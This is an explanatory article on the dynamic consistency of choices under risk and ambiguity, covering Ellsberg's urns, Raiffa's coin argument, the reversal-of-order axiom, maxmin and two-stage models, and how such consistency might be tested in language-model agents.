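# Dynamic consistency of AI agents' choices under risk and ambiguity

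## What does it mean for an agent's choices under uncertainty to be dynamically consistent?

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, an agent is dynamically consistent if, whatever it learns along the way, it later does what it planned to do in that situation. The agent can be a person, a company or a piece of software. Its plan can call for different actions depending on what it learns. For example, someone who plans to drive if it rains and cycle if it stays dry follows the plan by driving in the rain. They would be dynamically inconsistent if they learned only that it was raining and then cycled anyway.

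An agent that assigns a definite probability to everything it is unsure about, and weighs outcomes by those probabilities, can in theory keep to a plan easily. For example, the action that looked best in advance for rain still looks best once it rains. Difficulties arise when the agent knows some of the probabilities but not others. Many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently, and if an agent does too, its choices may depend on which uncertainty is resolved first.

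### Risk, ambiguity and expected utility

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, such as the toss of a fair coin, while ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown probabilities, such as a draw from a bag that somebody else has filled. The distinction goes back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921 (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026). However, Knight thought people facing unknown chances would form an estimate anyway and act on it as they would on any other probability (Machina and Siniscalchi, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2013). The modern literature began with the question of whether people really do this.

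Under risk, an agent chooses between lotteries, and under ambiguity, it chooses between acts. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities, such as €5 with probability ½ and nothing with probability ½. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as €5 if the marble is blue and nothing if it is yellow. A state is one complete way things might turn out. The outcomes of an act can also be lotteries, as when drawing a blue marble gives the agent a coin toss for €5.

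The standard way to value a lottery is by its expected utility. Give every outcome x a number u(x) for how good it is, multiply by the outcome's probability p, and add up:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If €5 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the expected utility of a bet for €5 is the probability of winning it. Acts come with no given probabilities, so the agent has to supply its own. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if it assigned a single subjective probability to every event and used those probabilities to maximise expected utility. Under one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, if two acts pay the same whenever some event does not happen, what they pay in that case should not affect the choice between them.

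### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns of red and black balls. Urn I holds 100 balls in an unknown proportion, anywhere from no red balls to 100. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black. A correct bet on the colour of one ball drawn from an urn pays $100, and a wrong one pays nothing.

Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But whether the bet is on red or black, the majority would rather draw from Urn II. Ellsberg acknowledged that he had gathered these answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but *Ever since Ellsberg* notes that many experiments have since documented the same pattern. Economists call it ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known chances over comparable bets with unknown ones.

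Each answer looks harmless on its own, but no probability fits both. Let r be the agent's probability of drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for the red bet means that r is less than ½. Preferring Urn II for the black bet means that 1 − r, the probability of drawing black from Urn I, is also less than ½, so r is more than ½. Dislike of risk doesn't explain the pattern, because all the bets have the same two prizes and differ only in the chance of winning. The small minority who prefer the unknown urn for both colours face the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

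Under the principle of insufficient reason, an agent that knows nothing favouring either colour should treat the two as equally likely, which makes it indifferent between the urns. Machina and Siniscalchi relate an objection by the economist John Maynard Keynes, that it is unclear whether all possible mixtures are equally likely or each single ball is equally likely to be red or black. Both readings give ½ for one draw, but they give different answers for several draws. The principle is also only advice, and Ellsberg's respondents had not followed it. Ellsberg thought their choices were deliberate. In the abstract of the paper's RAND version, he describes many of them as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. His critic Howard Raiffa concluded instead that people need more drill in the axioms. The same disagreement, over whether ambiguity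 aversion is a considered attitude or a mistake, applies to any machine that shows it.

### A coin and a bag of marbles

In a footnote, Ellsberg took care not to let people choose both the urn and the colour. He observed that if they could, they might flip a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, and this might change their choices. *Hedging and Ambiguity* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2016) reports an experiment built around this coin flip, and its set-up is the running example from here on.

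A bag holds 24 marbles, each blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion. The subject names one colour for heads and one for tails, and wins €5 if the marble drawn matches the colour named for the result of a fair coin toss. There are four possible bets. In the last column, b is the unknown share of blue marbles.

| Bet | Heads, blue | Heads, yellow | Tails, blue | Tails, yellow | Chance of winning |
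|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue either way | €5 | 0 | €5 | 0 | b |
| Blue if heads, yellow if tails | €5 | 0 | 0 | €5 | ½ |
| Yellow if heads, blue if tails | 0 | €5 | €5 | 0 | ½ |
| Yellow either way | 0 | €5 | 0 | €5 | 1 − b |

The bet "blue if heads, yellow if tails" wins with probability ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½, where b is the probability that the marble is blue. The subject needs heads if the marble is blue and tails if it is yellow, so the chance of winning is even whatever is in the bag. The two mixed bets are therefore hedges that remove the ambiguity and leave only the risk of the coin. It would seem that an ambiguity-averse agent should prefer them to a plain bet on either colour.

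But suppose the agent has made the mixed bet and the coin lands heads before anyone draws from the bag. The agent now holds a bet on blue from a bag of unknown composition, which is the kind of bet it dislikes.

### Trees, plans and conditional preferences

Decision theorists represent such before-and-after situations with decision trees. A tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance or the state of the world determines what happens next, and an outcome at the end of every path. Some branches lead to further choices, often after the agent has learned something. A plan specifies in advance what the agent will do at each choice point it might reach. A conditional preference is a preference the agent holds if some event has occurred, such as a preference between keeping and selling a bet once a coin has come up heads.

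The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates decision trees with Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. His favorite plan is to hear them unbound and then sail home, but he foresees that if he is free to choose once he hears them, he will stay on the island for good. So he has himself tied to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. The song changes what Ulysses wants, whereas the agent in the coin and bag example still wants the same €5 after seeing heads. If that agent departs from its plan, the cause must lie in how it handles uncertainty.

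### Three things called order

The literature uses the word "order" for matters that are easy to run together.

Somebody may toss the coin before or after drawing the marble, with the same payments either way. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) explains that theorists have long linked ambiguity aversion to a liking for randomisation after the state of the world is settled. The paper's model has agents who dislike randomisation before the state is settled. So two agents who agree about the bag and the coin may still disagree about which order is better.

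An agent can choose before or after it receives information. An agent that names its colours before the coin toss is making a plan, while one that picks a colour after seeing heads is making a conditional choice. Oechssler and colleagues used an intermediate case as one of their three timings, in which someone shakes the coin under a cup and the subject chooses before the cup is lifted. The coin has already landed when the subject chooses, but the subject knows no more than before the toss.

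*Presentation order* is the order in which a form or prompt mentions things, regardless of the order in which they happen. It often affects choices, though it shouldn't. The decision sheet in the marble experiment always listed blue above yellow, and people chose "blue either way" much more often than "yellow either way", though nothing in the set-up favours blue. Anyone who ticked the first box each time would have made an unhedged bet, so the experimenters ran an extra session with yellow on top in the heads question, which meant that ticking the first box each time produced a hedge. The share of hedgers rose from 33% to 44%, but with groups of about 60 the difference was not statistically significant.

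The three are fairly easy to keep separate in laboratory experiments with people, because the coin is actually tossed at a particular time. A language model that answers a question about a coin and a bag receives all of it as text. The sentence about the coin may come first in the text even though the toss happens last in the story, and an experimenter who rewrites the story to move the toss will usually move the sentence too.

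### What counts as a language model's choice

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Software then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each choice the model makes is therefore a sample, and a model that chooses blue once may choose yellow when given the same prompt again. A model prefers one bet to another only in the sense that, given a certain prompt, it reliably picks that bet more often over many samples, even when the order of the two options is swapped. Evidence of dynamic inconsistency would be a gap between how often the model plans a choice and how often it makes that choice, rather than a disagreement between two samples.

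The choice also depends on the context window, which is all the text the model is given when it answers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put more than 1.2 million either-or questions to five models, either alone or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Changing the task affected the choices much more than rewording the question or changing the randomness of the sampling. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another (such as lives in one region for lives in another) changed by a median factor of 2.47. When the questions were about countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to the task. Its choices differed significantly between contexts in 33 of 60 comparisons, compared with 15 of 60 for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

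*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) is more reassuring. It sampled nine models' preferences over air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers stabilized quickly and changed little when the questions were reworded or reordered, although the models agreed little with one another. The two results are probably compatible, since the models in the other study responded to the surrounding task and hardly to the wording. That sensitivity to the task is a problem for dynamic consistency, because a question about a plan and a question about what to do now are almost by definition different contexts, and a model's answer may shift between them for reasons unrelated to the coin.

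What a model reports about itself can also differ from what it chooses. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares a model's stated preference, the principle it claims to follow, with its revealed preference, the principle that fits its choices in detailed scenarios. This comparison was not possible for Claude, which stayed neutral on the basic prompts. Similarly, a model that says "I would keep the bet if the coin came up heads" is only describing a plan, and it chooses that plan when it gives a binding instruction to keep the bet.

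*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures ambiguity aversion as the share of trials in which a model chooses an urn with a known 50–50 mix over one with an unknown mix, when drawing red wins the prize. A high share for red alone would also fit a model that assigns red a low probability in the unknown urn, so Ellsberg's argument requires the model to prefer the known urn when the other colour wins too.

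A software agent built on a language model may call that model hundreds of times during one task, and several copies may work in parallel. The copies have the same trained weights but share no memory except for whatever text the surrounding program passes between them. The call that makes a decision can therefore be different from the one that planned it. Whether the two calls count as one agent is partly a matter of definition, but for questions of consistency it usually makes sense to treat the whole system, including the notes it keeps, as the agent.

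If an agent is programmed with an explicit decision rule, we can work out from the rule whether it will keep its plans, whereas we have to test a language model by experiment. For example, a program might store a range for the share of blue marbles, say from 0.4 to 0.6, and value every bet by its lowest expected utility within that range. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. If €5 has a utility of 1, the program values a bet on either colour at 0.4 and the mixed bet at 0.5 every time it runs, however the question is worded.

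### Four questions about the same bet

Under the axiom of reversal of order, it should not matter to the holder of "blue if heads, yellow if tails" whether the coin or the marble comes first. The statistician Francis Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1963 compared the two kinds of uncertainty to a roulette wheel and a horse race, thought it "immaterial whether the wheel is spun before or after the race". The payments are the same in either order, which supports their view. But if the coin comes first and lands heads, the agent is left holding a bet on blue, and may think the order does matter.

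Reduction of compound lotteries concerns only known chances. Suppose the experimenter fills the bag by picking one of the 25 possible mixtures with equal probability, and tells the agent so. The overall chance of blue is then exactly ½, so an agent that satisfies reduction values a bet on blue as much as a bet on the coin. An agent that violates reduction may prefer the coin bet, even though the bag is no longer ambiguous.

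Dynamic consistency becomes relevant when the agent can act after the toss. Suppose the maxmin program holds the mixed bet and is told in advance that, between the toss and the draw, it may swap the bet for a lottery that wins €5 with probability 0.45. Before the toss, its best plan is never to swap, since keeping the bet whatever happens is worth 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the range is still 0.4 to 0.6, because the toss gives no information about the bag. The program now values its bet on blue at 0.4, so it swaps. It would also swap after tails, for the same reason. It therefore ends up with a 45% chance of winning instead of the 50% it had planned to keep, even though its plan already accounted for both outcomes of the toss.

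The program swaps because, once it has seen heads, it ignores what it would have held after tails. Machina and Siniscalchi describe this attitude as "bygones are bygones", and the literature on ambiguity calls it consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. A program that still considered the bet on yellow it would have held after tails could take into account that the two bets balanced each other, and keep to its plan. But it would need a record of what it would have held after tails, which a fresh copy of a language model told only "the coin came up heads; keep or swap?" does not have.

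## Should it matter whether the coin is tossed before or after the draw?

The maxmin program lost its even chance of winning because somebody offered it a swap between the toss and the draw. If there is no swap and nobody can change anything once the agent has named its colours, reversal of order looks even harder to deny. But an agent that dislikes ambiguity can accept this axiom only by giving up another that looks just as obvious.

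### Horse races and roulette wheels

Anscombe and Aumann wanted to define subjective probability by measuring it against known probabilities. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) explain the construction in *About Subjective Probability*. The roulette wheel stands for the known probabilities and the horse race for the unknown ones. The agent compares two bets, each of which gives the best prize for a win and the worst prize for a loss. The first bet wins if a given state occurs, and the second wins with known chance p. The agent's probability for the state is the p at which it is indifferent between the two bets. So its probability for blue is the chance of winning at which it would just as soon bet on the roulette wheel as on a blue marble.

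The wheel can spin before the race, to decide which ticket the agent gets, or after it, when the winning horse determines which spin the agent gets. Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the agent maximises expected utility over both kinds of spin, and they added two axioms to connect them. The first is monotonicity, which means that replacing what a ticket pays in some state with a better lottery never makes the whole ticket worse. The second is reversal of order.

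To write reversal of order in symbols, take two acts f and g and a fair coin. Let C(f, g) stand for tossing the coin first: the agent holds f after heads and g after tails, and then learns the state. Let D(f, g) stand for drawing first: the agent learns the state s, and then the coin decides whether it gets f(s) or g(s), the amounts that f and g pay in that state. The axiom is

C(f, g) ∼ D(f, g) for all acts f and g,

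where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. The same goes for wheels with more slots or unequal chances. If f is the bet on blue and g is the bet on yellow, C and D are the two versions of the mixed bet "blue if heads, yellow if tails".

Indifference between C and D is a stronger requirement than it seems. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and the agent values the bet on blue at B and the bet on yellow at Y. By expected utility, C is worth ½B + ½Y. In D, the agent has an even chance of the prize whichever marble is drawn, so by monotonicity D is worth ½. If the agent is indifferent between C and D, then B + Y = 1. The two values add up like probabilities, which is the result Anscombe and Aumann wanted. An agent that values each bet at 0.25 violates at least one of their axioms.

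Most later work uses Peter Fishburn's simpler 1970 framework, which leaves out the first wheel. An act assigns a lottery to each state, and to mix two acts is to mix their lotteries state by state. The draw therefore always comes first. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that this notation makes the mixed bet identical to a plain bet on heads, since both give an even chance whatever the state. They also describe a bet on a coin and an urn of red and black balls. After heads, it pays $10 for red and $1 for black. After tails, it pays nothing for red and $9 for black. Red therefore gives an even chance of $10 or nothing, and black an even chance of $1 or $9. Both average $5, so for a risk-neutral agent, monotonicity makes the bet exactly as good as a coin toss for $10. But if the coin is tossed first and lands heads,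 the agent holds a bet that pays $9 more for red than for black, on an urn it knows nothing about.

The timing of the coin toss makes no difference to an agent that maximizes subjective expected utility, but it matters to one that is averse to ambiguity.

### What the mixed bet is worth

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maxmin expected utility its axioms in 1989. Let the chance of blue, b, lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The prize is worth 1, so a bet on blue is worth the smallest b in the range, 0.25. A bet on yellow is worth the smallest 1 − b, which is also 0.25. For the mixed bet, there are two calculations:

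draw first: min over b of (½b + ½(1 − b)) = 0.5

coin first, each branch valued separately: ½ × min b + ½ × min (1 − b) = 0.25

In the draw-first calculation, the agent looks for one worst case for the whole bet, but b cancels out, so no value of b is worse than any other. In the coin-first calculation, it assumes b = 0.25 after heads and b = 0.75 after tails. Each value is the worst case for the bet the agent holds at that point, but a single bag cannot have both values.

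The gap also appears under a less pessimistic rule. Ellsberg (2001), in his 1962 doctoral dissertation *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, uses the same range but averages the worst case with a best guess of ½. If the prize is worth 1, this rule gives 0.375 for a bet on one colour and 0.5 for a coin toss between the two colours.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa objected to Ellsberg in 1961 that people can toss the coin themselves. If somebody has already drawn a ball from the unknown urn and hidden it, an agent that tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of being right, whether the ball is red or black. So the freedom to bet on either colour from the unknown urn should be worth at least as much as a bet on an urn with a known 50–50 mix. Raiffa tried this argument on students at Harvard. According to Ellsberg, most of them would first offer considerably more for the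 known urn, for example $35 against $5, but Raiffa reported that they eventually offered the same for both after he pointed out the coin.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, make the point more strongly with a known urn that holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The subject can bet on white from this urn, or on green or yellow from an urn of unknown composition. Betting on white wins with probability 49%, while tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 50%, whatever the second urn contains. So somebody who bets on white to avoid ambiguity has a lower chance of winning than with the coin toss, and faces no less ambiguity.

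Ellsberg accepted the arithmetic but replied that the argument needs a free choice of colour, which his own examples deliberately did not allow. If the only bet on offer is on red from the unknown urn, tossing a coin can't remove the ambiguity, and he guessed that Raiffa's students would go back to offering $5 for it. That seems right, as far as it goes. Raiffa found a way to remove the ambiguity that ambiguity-averse people often have and tend to overlook, but this doesn't show that they are wrong to dislike an ambiguous bet when they have no such option.

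Another reply is that the agent may not stick to the coin's result. Suppose the coin lands heads, which the agent has assigned to green. The agent now faces a single ambiguous bet, which it still dislikes, while another toss looks like an even chance, so it tosses again. Kuzmics and colleagues note that this could go on forever, or end with the agent betting on white after all. Tossing a coin in one's head therefore helps only an agent that can commit to the result. In the marble experiment, as Oechssler and colleagues point out, the experimenters bound subjects to the result by paying out automatically on whichever colour the subject had named for that side of the coin.

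Raiffa's argument becomes very strong when an agent has a coin and a way to commit. Kuzmics proved in 2017 that if such an agent's choices fit the standard models of ambiguity aversion, they also fit subjective expected utility. The agent might still dislike ambiguity, but nobody could tell from its behaviour.

But in Raiffa's argument, the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed. If the agent tosses the coin first and then values each branch separately, as in the coin-first calculation, it sees no hedge, whether or not it is committed. His argument works only if the draw comes first or the order doesn't matter to the agent.

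### Two axioms that cannot both hold

The case for valuing each branch separately rests on an axiom called statewise monotonicity. Write f ≻ f′ when the agent strictly prefers f to f′. Then

if f ≻ f′ and g ≻ g′, then C(f, g) ≻ C(f′, g′).

Under this condition, if the agent will be happier with its ticket after heads and also after tails, it should be happier with it before the toss. The condition compares acts after each result of the coin, whereas Anscombe and Aumann's monotonicity compares lotteries within each state of the world.

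In *Randomize at your own risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) prove that a strictly ambiguity-averse agent cannot satisfy both this axiom and reversal of order unless it sometimes prefers less money to more. They use a known bag with one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag with two chips that could each be either colour. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn chip pays €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one. An agent that dislikes ambiguity enough still prefers the known bag, whether it is betting on red or on blue.

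1. By statewise monotonicity, it prefers a coin toss between the two known-bag bets to a coin toss between the two unknown-bag bets, when the toss comes first.
2. By reversal of order, it has the same preference when the toss comes last.
3. When the toss comes last, the two known-bag bets add up to an even chance of €10 whichever chips come out. The two unknown-bag bets add up to an even chance of €10.20.
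4. So the agent prefers an even chance of €10 to an even chance of €10.20.

The proof does not depend on maxmin or any other particular rule for handling ambiguity, and it does not require the agent to maximize expected utility.

The statistician John Pratt had put essentially this argument to Ellsberg in private. A coin decides whether Ellsberg will bet on red or on black, and before the flip he must say which urn he would use in each case. Pratt thought Ellsberg must name the known urn both times, since he would "soon regret" any other decision after the flip. But naming the unknown urn both times gives exactly the same chances of winning, so it is unreasonable to prefer one plan to the other. Pratt relied on statewise monotonicity when he appealed to regret, and he assumed that the order of the toss and the draw doesn't matter when he appealed to equal chances. Ellsberg agreed that he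 had no reasonable basis for preferring either plan. He denied that this conflicted with preferring the known urn when betting on a single colour, and he accepted that his decision rule violated the independence axiom behind Pratt's reasoning.

Ellsberg's way out is easier to defend for an agent that cannot change its bet after the toss. This agent never acts on the preferences it would have after heads, so it loses nothing by ignoring them when it values the whole plan. If the agent will be free to choose again after the toss, statewise monotonicity also describes what it will do, and it may not carry out a plan that ignores this.

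The clash is also a practical problem for experimenters. Many use a random incentive system, in which they ask a subject several questions and pay for one chosen at random. A subject who thinks about all the questions together can treat the random choice as Raiffa's coin. They might then bet on the unknown bag for both colours and appear indifferent to ambiguity. Yaron Azrieli and colleagues showed that statewise monotonicity is exactly the condition under which subjects do best by answering each question truthfully.

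### Why mixing can look good or pointless

In 1989, Schmeidler used the draw-first framework to define ambiguity aversion. If an ambiguity-averse agent is indifferent between f and g, it should like D(f, g) at least as much as either, because the coin evens out what the agent gets across the states. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin model has the same axiom. If f and g do well and badly in the same states, the coin has nothing to even out, so Schmeidler's agent gains nothing from mixing them.

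This preference for mixtures depends partly on how the theorist models the coin. Agents with non-additive beliefs can strictly prefer to randomise in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, but Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) show in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation* that these agents don't do so in Savage's. Savage's framework has no separate roulette wheel, so the coin is part of the state of the world. The marble example therefore has four states, one for each combination of coin and marble.

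The marbles show why the preference disappears. In Schmeidler's model, the agent has a capacity instead of a probability. A capacity v gives each event a number from 0 to 1, but the numbers for blue and yellow may add up to less than 1. A bet that pays 1 if an event happens is worth the capacity of that event, so let v(blue) = v(yellow) = 0.25. Ambiguity aversion corresponds to a convex capacity, one that for any events E and F satisfies

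v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F).

The coin is fair, so v(heads) = v(tails) = ½. Convexity immediately gives v(E) ≥ v(E and heads) + v(E and tails). Applying it to the pair "E" and "heads", and then to the pair "E or heads" and "tails", gives the opposite inequality. Every event's capacity is therefore the sum of a heads part and a tails part:

v(blue) = v(heads and blue) + v(tails and blue) = 0.25

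v(mixed bet wins) = v(heads and blue) + v(tails and yellow)

If the agent doesn't care which side of the coin goes with which colour, the two parts of v(blue) are 0.125 each, and so are the two parts of v(yellow). The mixed bet is then worth 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, the same as a plain bet. This matches Eichberger and Kelsey's conclusion that such agents are indifferent to randomising unless they strictly prefer one randomising device to another with the same probabilities.

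That calculation gives the coin-first answer without specifying when the coin is tossed. A maxmin agent reaches the same 0.25 if it thinks the coin and the marble might be linked, with a probability of ⅛ for each winning combination and ⅜ for each losing one. The coin is still fair under that distribution, but it usually lands on the losing side for the marble drawn. A maxmin agent that is sure the coin is independent of the bag rules this distribution out and values the mixed bet at 0.5, even in Savage's framework. So the disagreement may be about whether the agent can be sure of that independence.

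### When does somebody fill the bag?

Several later models drop reversal of order. One is Kyoungwon Seo's 2009 model, which treats ambiguity as a lottery over possible lotteries. Kota Saito in 2015, and Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang in 2020, focused on when the contents of the bag become fixed, which the coin-and-draw story leaves out.

Their models describe a pessimistic agent as if it were playing against an opponent called Nature, which picks the composition worst for the agent. If Nature has to pick before the toss, the coin protects the agent, because no composition is bad after both heads and tails. If Nature picks after the toss, it can choose a bag with few blue marbles after heads and one with few yellow marbles after tails. Ke and Zhang's rule, double maxmin expected utility, allows for both. Nature first chooses a scenario, which is a set of probability distributions, and after the randomisation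 it chooses the worst distribution in that set.

In the marble example, a bag filled before the toss corresponds to many scenarios, each with a single value of b, and the mixed bet is worth ½b + ½(1 − b) = 0.5 in all of them. A bag filled after the toss corresponds to one scenario that contains the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75, and the bet is worth 0.25. In Baillon and colleagues' example of a bag of two chips, the value likewise falls from half the utility of the prize to zero, because both chips might be the wrong colour. Saito's model takes a weighted average of the two cases, so with equal weights the mixed bet in the marble example would be worth 0.375.

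For a physical bag, the timing of the toss should probably matter only if the result could influence what is in the bag, and tossing the coin before the draw doesn't by itself make that possible. A coin tossed today can't affect a bag filled yesterday, so the mixed bet wins half the time whatever the bag contains. An agent that values this bet at 0.25 would trade it for a lottery with a 30% chance of the same prize, with no obvious benefit in return. However, 0.25 is a sensible value for a cautious agent if a hostile experimenter fills the bag after seeing the coin. The case for that value is much weaker if the bag is filled after the toss by someone who can't see the result.

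Monet and Vergopoulos argue that many decision problems don't specify which uncertainty resolves first, and that the agent's choice of timing is then subjective. The mixed bet also has two equally correct descriptions. In one, the coin determines whether the agent bets on blue or yellow, which sounds like a way to reduce ambiguity. In the other, the marble's color determines whether the agent bets on heads (if it is blue) or tails (if it is yellow), which sounds like a way to add ambiguity to an unambiguous coin toss. The draw-first framework can't represent an agent that dislikes the bet under the second description. Monet and Vergopoulos's model can, because it reverses the timing. The agent values the ambiguous bet it would hold after each result of the coin, then averages these values. Ambiguity aversion in this model is a dislike of letting ambiguous events determine which unambiguous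 bet the agent holds. It can also be stronger than in Schmeidler's model, since the agent faces the ambiguity once for every possible result of the coin.

An agent that works through its uncertainties step by step in this way may prefer to learn things later. Kochov, in *Ambiguity and the Value of Late Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that two sources of uncertainty can hedge each other when they resolve together, and that the agent loses this hedge if one resolves earlier and the agent values the remaining uncertainty separately. In *Randomization preference and the reversal of order axiom*, Calford (2026) tested expected utility, Raiffa's view and the Saito and Ke–Zhang view against one another as descriptions of people's choices, and the results fit none of them.

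### Agents that would rather not toss

In all of these models, tossing a coin first may not help an agent that is indifferent between the two bets, but it does no harm. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Yutaro Akita and Kensei Nakamura argue that it can do harm. They consider somebody who knows little about Athens or Beijing and faces two bets, one on whether it is at least 20°C in Athens and the other on whether it is at least 20°C in Beijing. An agent holding one bet has to worry about only one city's temperature. If a coin decides which bet to hold, the agent has to worry about both temperatures and still ends up with an ambiguous bet whichever way the coin lands.

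Their agent chooses a range of probabilities from those available, which takes mental effort, and applies maxmin within it. It has to use the same range for every bet the coin might select. One of their examples, in which choosing a range takes no effort, can be adapted to the marbles. Suppose the agent can choose any range of width 0.5 for the share of blue. It chooses 0.5 to 1 for a bet on blue and 0 to 0.5 for a bet on yellow, so each bet is worth 0.5 on its own. If a coin is tossed first to decide between the two bets, the agent must use one range for both, and the package is worth only 0.25. If the draw comes first, the package gives an even chance of winning whichever marble is drawn, so it is worth 0.5.

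Akita and Nakamura see it as an advantage that their agent avoids a form of dynamic inconsistency. An agent attracted to a coin tossed before the draw, as Ke and Zhang's can be, may prefer a toss between two bets to a third bet that it ranks above both. The maxmin program that swapped its bet for a 45% chance of winning had such preferences. An agent averse to tossing first never chooses to toss between two bets when a better bet is available.

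But it can go wrong in the opposite direction. The agent in the zero-cost example values the coin-first package at 0.25, so before the toss it would plan to swap the package for the same 45% lottery. If it can choose its range afresh after the toss, it will value whichever bet it holds at 0.5 and refuse to swap.

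## What if an agent treats ambiguity as a lottery over lotteries?

A maxmin agent has a range of possible chances and no opinion about which of them are more likely. Another agent looking at the bag of marbles may well think, for example, that an even mix is more likely than 24 blue marbles. To this agent, a bet on blue is a lottery over lotteries. The first stage determines which mix the bag holds, and the second stage is the draw from that mix. The first-stage probabilities are subjective, but they are still probabilities, so it is not obvious why this agent would prefer to bet on a coin.

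Suppose the agent thinks the marbles are either all yellow, half blue or all blue, and gives each possibility a probability of ⅓. The prize again has a utility of 1.

### Multiplying out the stages

An agent that satisfies reduction of compound lotteries multiplies the chance of winning with each mix by the probability of that mix, and adds up the results:

⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = ½

To this agent, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow are both coin tosses. Other beliefs about the mix don't produce Ellsberg's pattern either, because reduction leaves an expected utility maximiser with a single probability of blue, and no single probability makes both colours look worse than a coin. The agent may prefer to bet on blue because it thinks the bag is mostly blue, but it doesn't dislike the bag for being ambiguous, so economists call it ambiguity neutral. The same result holds without expected utility.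 As long as the agent reduces and prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, at least one of the colours must look at least as good as a coin.

So an agent with beliefs about the mix can be ambiguity averse only if it values a two-stage lottery differently from the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances.

### Segal's two-stage agent

Segal (1987), in *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion*, modelled an ambiguous bet as a two-stage lottery and dropped the reduction axiom. Working backwards, the agent finds the sure amount that is as good as a bet on each possible mix of balls in the urn, then values the first stage as a lottery over these amounts.

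This procedure relies on an axiom called compound independence, which says that if an agent replaces one of the lotteries inside a compound lottery with one it prefers, it must also prefer the new compound lottery. (Statewise monotonicity is a similar condition for when the lotteries inside are ambiguous bets.) Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, points out that reduction and compound independence, together with continuity, imply expected utility. Either reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. So an agent that keeps compound independence but departs from expected utility in one-stage lotteries must give up reduction.

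Segal's agent departs from expected utility by distorting probabilities. It values a chance p of the prize at f(p), where f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Take f(p) = p², which makes a fair coin worth 0.25. The bet on blue is worth 0 if there are no blue marbles, 0.25 if half are blue, and 1 if all are. The agent has a ⅔ chance of getting at least 0.25, and a ⅓ chance of getting a further 0.75 on top. It distorts these chances as well:

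f(⅔) × 0.25 + f(⅓) × 0.75 = 0.444 × 0.25 + 0.111 × 0.75 = 0.194

That is less than the 0.25 for the coin. Since 0.194 is about 0.44², the agent is indifferent between this bet and a known 44% chance of the prize. A bet on yellow has the same value, so the agent's choices follow Ellsberg's pattern. Segal proved that this pattern arises whenever f is convex and meets two further technical conditions, as p² does.

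Segal's agent doesn't care whether uncertainty resolves early or late, as long as it resolves all at once. If it knows that the bag is equally likely to be all blue or all yellow, learning which leaves no uncertainty about the draw. The agent therefore distorts the chance of ½ only once and values the bet at 0.25, the same as a bet on a coin. It values the bet less than the coin only when some uncertainty resolves in each stage. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) later showed that the model can also account for a group of examples, devised by Mark Machina, that are problematic for Schmeidler's capacities.

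### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, which *Econometrica* published in 2005, leave probabilities undistorted. Their agent maximises expected utility over lotteries and also over its uncertainty about the mix, but it is more cautious about the mix. It values an act f at

V(f) = Σ μ(π) φ(Eπ u(f))

Here π is a probability distribution the agent thinks might be right, μ(π) is how likely the agent thinks it is, and Eπ u(f) is the expected utility of f if π is right. If the function φ is a straight line, the agent in effect multiplies the probabilities across the stages and behaves like any subjective expected utility maximiser. If φ is concave, a fall in expected utility lowers the agent's valuation of f more than an equal rise increases it, so the agent is ambiguity averse.

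Let φ be the square root. The score of a bet on blue is

⅓ × √0 + ⅓ × √½ + ⅓ × √1 = 0.569

The bet scores 0.569 and a known chance p scores √p, so the bet is as good as a known chance of 0.569², or about 0.32. The same is true of a bet on yellow, while a bet on a fair coin is as good as a known chance of 0.5.

Klibanoff and colleagues explain the extra caution with the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed. The experts give different probabilities, and the manager has some idea of how far to trust each of them. The manager has much less evidence for a hunch that one expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed than for a 20% chance in a lottery, and so may want to treat the hunch with more care.

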